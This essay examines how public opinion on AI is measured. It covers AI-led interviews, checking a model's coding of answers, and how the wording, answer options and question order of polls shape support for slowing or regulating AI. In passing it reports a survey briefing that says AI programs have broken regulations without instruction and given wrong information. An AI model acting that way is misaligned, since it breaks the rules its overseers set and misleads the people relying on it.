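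To replace a Delphi study on AI risk, a simulated panel would have to predict what a new human panel would say about long-range questions, including how much the human panelists would disagree. If the aim is accurate forecasts rather than a survey of expert opinion, the simulated panel would need a good track record of forecasting, as human forecasters do.

### Models as interviewers

The third use of language models is to interview real people. The largest example comes from Anthropic, which built an interviewing tool on its model Claude. It first tested the tool in 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. In December 2025 it invited Claude users to be interviewed for a larger study. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries responded within a week, in 70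 languages. The questions covered what they wanted from AI, whether it had delivered this and what they feared.

Anthropic says that Claude adjusts its follow-up questions to each answer. This gives more depth than a poll, where someone who answers "somewhat concerned" about AI can't say why. One participant in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* credited Claude with helping to correct a misdiagnosis that had lasted nine years. Another had no savings and hoped that using AI better would help.

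The study was large but not representative, because it covered only users of one company's product who chose to take part. Only about half of American adults use any chatbot, so the study left out most people who avoid AI because they dislike or distrust it. People may also be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them. To learn what Americans in general think, Anthropic ran a separate study, in which only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is built and used.

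Claude sorted the 80,508 conversations so that the answers could be reported as percentages, and researchers checked and interpreted the findings. The main risk is that a model makes more mistakes with some people's answers than with others'. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* cites a 2025 study of interviews in which such errors varied with refugee status, gender and education. Suppose half of graduates and half of non-graduates mention a fear of losing their job, but the model misses 10% of these mentions from graduates and 30% from non-graduates. The results would show a false gap between graduates (45%) and non-graduates (35%).

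The standard check is to have people code a random sample of the same answers and compare. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, $p_e$ is high, so even 90% agreement can be little better than chance. Sehgal and colleagues used a model to find AI help in the donated chat histories, compared its results with human judgements of 100 submissions, and got a kappa of 0.76. For interviews, researchers should make this comparison separately for each language and social group, since a high overall kappa can hide the kind of error in the example.

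An AI-led interview could replace a survey of the public if the participants came from a probability-based panel and the coding passed such a check. Researchers would also have to randomly assign people to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or an ordinary form, to see whether talking to an AI changes what people say about AI. None of this requires better models, and this use seems the closest of the three to being ready.

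## How wording, answer options and information change the public's answers

Five American polls published between September 18 and October 21, 2026 found that most people were worried about AI or wanted slower development or tighter rules. Quinnipiac, CBS News and AP-NORC each ran one. A Harvard research centre and the Harris Poll ran another, reported in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published the remaining one as *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AP-NORC (2026) names the funders of its poll, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives the full results on the pace of AI. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words.

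| Poll and sponsor | Who answered | Question and answer options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, run by the university | Adults, whom it normally reaches by dialling random numbers | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival (four levels) | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Same poll | Same | Independent safety standards for AI companies, "even if it slows down AI development" (support or oppose) | 86% support, 9% oppose |
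| Same poll | Same | What American AI companies should do about the pace of development (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, funded by the Associated Press and NORC | 2,140 adults on a probability-based panel | Pace of AI development ("too fast", "about right" or "too slow") | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| CBS News | Americans | Whether AI development should slow down or stop | Slow down but not stop |
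| Harvard and Harris | Voters, normally from opt-in panels | Regulation of AI by a bipartisan government agency | 74% in favour |
| Navigator Research | Americans | More or less regulation of AI | 66% more, 12% less |

Wording could explain much of the difference between two polls on the speed of AI development. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop, while 64% in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac offered two answers that favored less speed, and AP-NORC offered one. One of Quinnipiac's answers was that companies should stop only until someone could evaluate their systems' safety, which gave people a reason to choose it. AP-NORC also asked people to judge the current pace, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, so someone who found the pace about right could still want a safety check.

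Support for regulation ranged from 66% to 86%. "More regulation" means more than the rules people think already exist, so someone who believes the government tests AI models may want safety standards but not more regulation. The words "independent", "bipartisan" and "safety" may also raise support, since few people dislike them.

Most respondents in the same poll wanted AI to slow down, so for them the phrase "even if it slows down AI development" described a second benefit of the standards rather than a drawback. The 86% figure is therefore not evidence that support would hold if the standards had a drawback respondents cared about, such as higher prices.

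Comparing polls can suggest such explanations but can't prove them, because the polls also differ in who answered, when and how. For example, AP-NORC found that 30% of adults thought the country was heading in the right direction in October 2025, and 29% in February 2026. Between those dates, TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), which the polling company Morning Consult conducted for a network of technology executives, asked 1,978 registered voters a nearly identical question, and 40% chose "right direction". A ten-point gap between two AI polls may therefore have little to do with their wording. Dates matter too, since the share of Americans who told Navigator that AI was among their top five priorities rose from 16% to 21% between September and October.

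### What random halves show

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a wording experiment with 2,142 Americans that described AI's effects on the environment as either positive or negative. The positive description made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A few sentences about one side effect can therefore change people's views on policy, at least during the survey.

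The TechNet poll contains what looks like a small wording experiment. One group of 958 saw a statement that individual states should not be able to control AI development for the rest of the country. The other 1,020 people saw the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". With the two states named, agreement was 60% rather than 64%, a difference that could be chance. Disagreement was 23% rather than 17%, which is probably not chance if Morning Consult split the sample at random. About a fifth of Americans live in California or Texas, and some of them may not mind their state having influence.

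In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people preferred proposals that put safety first, but the two aims were not worded quite evenly. One was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" and the other "technological innovation in AI", so only the first included a reason to want it. "Innovation that could cure diseases" would have been a fairer comparison and might have reduced the preference for safety.

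### Agreeing with a statement

Many AI polls present a statement and ask whether people agree. *Surveys on other subjects* suggest that this raises agreement by around 10%, according to a review of earlier work in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025). Pollsters can measure the effect on a particular question by giving one random half the statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share $b$ of people agree with anything, and a share $p$ of the rest sincerely want AI to slow down. If everyone gives an answer, the shares who agree with the two versions are

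$$A_1=b+(1-b)p \qquad A_2=b+(1-b)(1-p)$$

Adding them gives $A_1+A_2=1+b$. If 71% of one half of respondents agree that AI should slow down and 39% of the other half agree that it shouldn't, the total is 110%, so $b$ is 10%. Then 68% of the people who answered sincerely want AI to slow down.

In a 2023 survey of Americans, 48.9% said AI was developing too fast, but about 71% agreed with statements that supported slowing it down. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports both figures and explains that the survey included some reversed statements but, to keep the questionnaire short, didn't vary the wording systematically. A 10% wording effect can't explain the 22-point gap by itself. Some people probably had no view on the pace of AI but saw no harm in slowing down.

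People can also support several policies that they would otherwise have to choose between when a poll asks about each one separately. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe, so at least a third must have supported both. A year later, Quinnipiac made people choose one option, and only 30% wanted to stop. The polls had different samples and wording, but Americans don't seem to have become less worried in between, so the format probably explains much of the difference.

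### A middle option or "not sure"

Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is useful to compare with the AP-NORC result because both surveys used probability-based panels. In February, Pew found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, while 16% chose "not sure". AP-NORC's September figures for the first three answers were 64%, 27% and 8%, which leaves almost nobody undecided. In AP-NORC's question about the direction of the country, fewer than 0.5% said they didn't know.

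The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both surveys, so people without a view seem to have mostly picked the other two answers when they had to choose. This isn't certain, because the surveys were seven months apart and news in between may have changed people's opinions. If Pew had left out the 16% without a view, it could have reported that 75% of people with an opinion thought AI was advancing too quickly.

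The TechNet poll shows something similar within one sample. Asked whether a single national standard for AI is important, 69% agreed, 12% disagreed and 19% had no opinion. Two questions later, the same people had to choose between a national policy and 50 state policies, with no "don't know" option. This time 71% chose the national policy, only two points more than had agreed before, and 29% chose state policies, more than double the share who had disagreed. The questions weren't identical, but many of the 29% may have had no firm view.

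Researchers disagree about whether to offer an answer that lets people avoid taking a side. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) left out a neutral option when it asked people about remote work, citing a 2002 study by the psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues, because some people pick the middle to avoid thinking. That makes sense for a familiar subject, but many people have no opinion on the details of AI policy, and forcing them to answer hides this.

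"Not sure" also means something different from a middle option. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 37% of Americans felt equally concerned and excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Those people have mixed feelings, so a pollster shouldn't count them as having no opinion.

### Which words, and which AI

In the same Pew survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. When Navigator asked about anxiety and hope in October, 40% were more anxious, 27% were more hopeful and 26% were equally both. The share who were more hopeful was three times the share who were more excited in Pew's survey. A person can hope that AI will find new medicines without being excited about AI. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) warns that even near-synonyms such as "concern", "worry" and "fear" may produce different answers.

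"AI" is also a vague term. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a secondraven blog post, compares two polls from 2025. Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked about concern and excitement, and found far more concern. The writer repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, interviewed them with the help of AI, and concluded that people had different kinds of AI in mind. This is only a blog post, but its explanation is plausible. A question about products may make people think of a chatbot they use, while a question about AI in general may make them think of job losses or weapons.

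Naming AI in a question can change answers as much as naming a use of it. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a survey of 2,257 likely voters for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate too much or too little. For AI, 68% worried about too little and 21% about too much. For business in general, 44% of the same voters worried about too little and 45% about too much. The difference was largest among Republicans, 25% of whom worried about too little regulation of business in general and 62% about too little regulation of AI. Results about "regulation" therefore can't stand in for results about regulating AI.

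Pollsters who want to follow a trend have to keep their question wording the same. Pew notes that its 2021 question described AI differently from later ones. The rise in concern from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023 is easier to trust because it came after the wording change and in the months following ChatGPT's release.

### China as a reason to slow down or speed up

Pollsters often mention China in arguments both for and against regulation when they test support for it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on 1,741 registered voters, reports that they consistently chose rules over keeping America's lead. In the TechNet poll, 67% were concerned that a patchwork of state laws would make it harder "to beat adversaries like China". The two results are compatible, because someone may worry about China and still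 worry more about safety. In 2025, Gallup found that Americans wanted the country to advance in AI and to keep its safety rules.

When AP-NORC asked people to rate several aims for government policy, about eight in ten said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Because people could rate every aim highly, the order of the aims is more informative than the percentages. Measuring how mentioning China changes support for a rule would require a wording experiment.

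### The order of questions and answers

People may favour whichever answer they read or hear first, so AP-NORC reverses the options for half its sample on some questions. Pew does something similar when it asks whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs, but always puts "will not make much difference" and "not sure" last. Reversing the options makes the effect roughly cancel out across the sample, though individuals may still favour the first option.

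Earlier questions can also influence answers to later ones, and this effect is harder to deal with. Someone who has just answered five questions about cyberattacks still has them in mind when answering a sixth about regulation. A pollster can ask the main question first or randomize the order. *Can Humans Detect AI?* puts its open-ended questions before the multiple-choice ones for this reason, citing general survey research from 1999. Readers can check for the problem only if the pollster publishes the whole questionnaire in order.

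### Concern and importance

A person can have an opinion about AI without caring much about it. Gallup (2026) regularly asks Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, without offering a list of answers. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% gave an answer Gallup counted under "advancement of computers/technology". Two months later, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

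The Gallup figure probably leaves out some worries about AI, since a person who fears losing their job to it may just say "unemployment". People also gave only about 1.3 answers each, so an issue that came third on everyone's list would hardly appear. Navigator gives people a list and asks for their top five issues. The share choosing AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026 and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation, at 61%. A list reminds people of issues they wouldn't have mentioned, so the rise is more informative than the level. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported at the end of October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' leading priorities.

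Concern about particular harms also depends on how the question is asked. Navigator found that a majority of Americans were concerned about each possible harm on its list, from job losses to higher energy costs. When it asked for their top two concerns, only 44% chose the most common answer, safety and security, a group that included cyberattacks, scams, weapons and threats to humanity.

Asking people how an issue would affect their vote doesn't solve the problem. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. When Navigator asked people to choose five issues a month later, only 7% included AI. The Demand Progress question gave people no other issue to weigh against this one, so most of the 46% were probably just saying that they disliked the idea.

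### Polls for a campaign

In November 2025, Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. Organisations on both sides published polls that month, and each reported strong public support for its position. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the plan, worked with YouGov on its survey, described in *Poll*.

| Sponsor | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
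| TechNet | "A single national development policy" on AI, or "50 individual states mandating their own" | 71% national, 29% states |
| Institute for Family Studies | Using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence" | 19% support, 57% oppose, 24% unsure |
| Demand Progress | Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | 52% yes, 35% no, 12% unsure |

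TechNet's wording makes state laws sound like a burden. The Institute for Family Studies' wording makes a national policy sound like a ban. It also gives people a second reason to object, since some dislike putting unrelated rules into a military bill. Demand Progress also campaigned against the plan, but its question is more balanced than the other two.

The results are compatible, because a country can have a national policy and still let states add to it. Most people seem to want that. When Demand Progress offered this choice, 53% preferred a federal minimum that states could exceed, and 34% preferred a single national standard. Even in the TechNet poll, 70% agreed that national standards can still let states address their own residents' concerns. TechNet's main question didn't offer this option, which may explain its 71% result.

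The order of TechNet's questions also favored a national policy. Before people chose between national and state policies, they answered questions about China winning the AI race, clear rules for American companies and other countries moving faster. They then answered about a dozen more questions, most of which gave reasons to prefer a national policy. When they chose again, "after learning more", support for a national policy rose from 71% to 75%, the figure TechNet (2025) used in its headline.

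The four-point rise is surprisingly small after so much one-sided material. Nobody can tell how much of the rise the material caused, because every respondent saw the material. But the answer options probably contributed more to TechNet's result than the arguments did.

Summaries can change the meaning further. TechNet asked people whether they agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to find security weaknesses and should not set *national* security standards for AI. This statement combines two claims, and few people think local authorities should set national security policy. The list of key findings left out the word "national", which makes the 68% who agreed seem to oppose any state or local security standards.

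Readers can see this only because TechNet published the full questionnaire. Demand Progress also published its questions, but its survey has a different weakness. The early questions have about 2,257 answers and the last has 1,468, apparently because people quit partway through. If those who stayed cared more about AI, the later results are less representative than the earlier ones.

### Information before the question

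Some pollsters explain a policy before asking about it. The AI Policy Institute (2026), which favours regulation, told likely voters that the government was working with AI companies to test whether advanced models could help with cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks before the models were released. It then presented arguments. An explanation like this helps people who have never heard of the policy, but it also gives them a list of dangers to think about, and few will have time to think of objections.

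The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, gives people a longer briefing. Its questionnaire on AI cites estimates of the technology's economic effects, including one by Goldman Sachs. It then describes how existing AI programs have broken regulations without being told to, given wrong information, made flawed decisions and treated some groups unfairly, before turning to policy. For its February 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Program recruited 2,509 Americans through opt-in panels such as Cint and Dynata, and a briefing can't correct for the people those panels miss.

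A deliberative poll goes further by adding discussion. Researchers draw a random sample and ask its members for their opinions. The participants then read a balanced briefing, talk in small groups with a moderator, and put questions to experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questions again. The organisers also survey a control group that gets neither the briefing nor the discussion, because opinions may change over the same period for other reasons. If $D$ is support among participants and $C$ is support in the control group, the effect of deliberation is

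$$(D_{\text{after}}-D_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose support for slowing AI falls from 60% to 56% among participants, while an alarming news story raises it from 60% to 66% in the control group. The effect is −10 points (−4 minus 6), more than twice the fall among participants.

### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a simpler before-and-after study. In March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Attendees' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment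 rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it.

The rise is much smaller than it looks. People picked one of seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median could go from 50% to 70% but not to a value in between. In principle, one person switching from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range could have been enough to move it. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down.

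The 70% is also weak evidence of what the public thinks. These people chose to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and their median was already 50% before Soares spoke, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in ESPAI. Kestin and Soares adapted the question from ESPAI's, but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They also offered ranges, with "roughly a coin flip" in the middle, whereas ESPAI had let people write any number. Both changes could have raised the answers.

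Another question used the same wording as earlier surveys. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll of voters, 70% agreed, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who took a survey in 2024. Opinion may have changed between the surveys, but such a wide range on identical wording is a good reason to check who was surveyed.

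The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice or wanting to be polite to the speaker. About 180 people attended, and 40 of them answered only the first survey. If those 40 were less impressed than the rest, the matched answers overstate the change. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possible social pressure.

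Of the 15 people who said they knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. This fits the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where people who already had firm views hardly changed them in eight weeks. But the audience rated its knowledge only after the event, and the talk may have affected those ratings. Someone who had just found the arguments new and convincing might well decide that they had known only "a little".

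### Considered opinion and the opinion people hold

People's existing opinions on broad questions about AI seem fairly firm. Most Americans thought AI was moving too fast whether or not "not sure" was an answer option, and polls by several organisations found that most wanted more regulation. But on state AI laws, which few people had probably thought about before being polled, changing the answer options reversed the majority.

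For a question like that, a legislator would learn more from people who had heard both sides. But those people no longer resemble the rest of the public, who will judge the new law without having read the briefing. A party deciding what to campaign on needs to know what the public thinks now, including how little it thinks about AI compared with inflation.

Considered opinion also depends on who wrote the briefing. If a positive or negative account of AI's environmental effects can change support for regulation, so can the choice of examples in a supposedly neutral document. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning groups to read briefings written by opposing sides and then holding the same discussion with each group. If the groups reached similar conclusions, the result would be hard to attribute to the choice of facts. Asking everyone again six months later would show whether their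 opinions had lasted.
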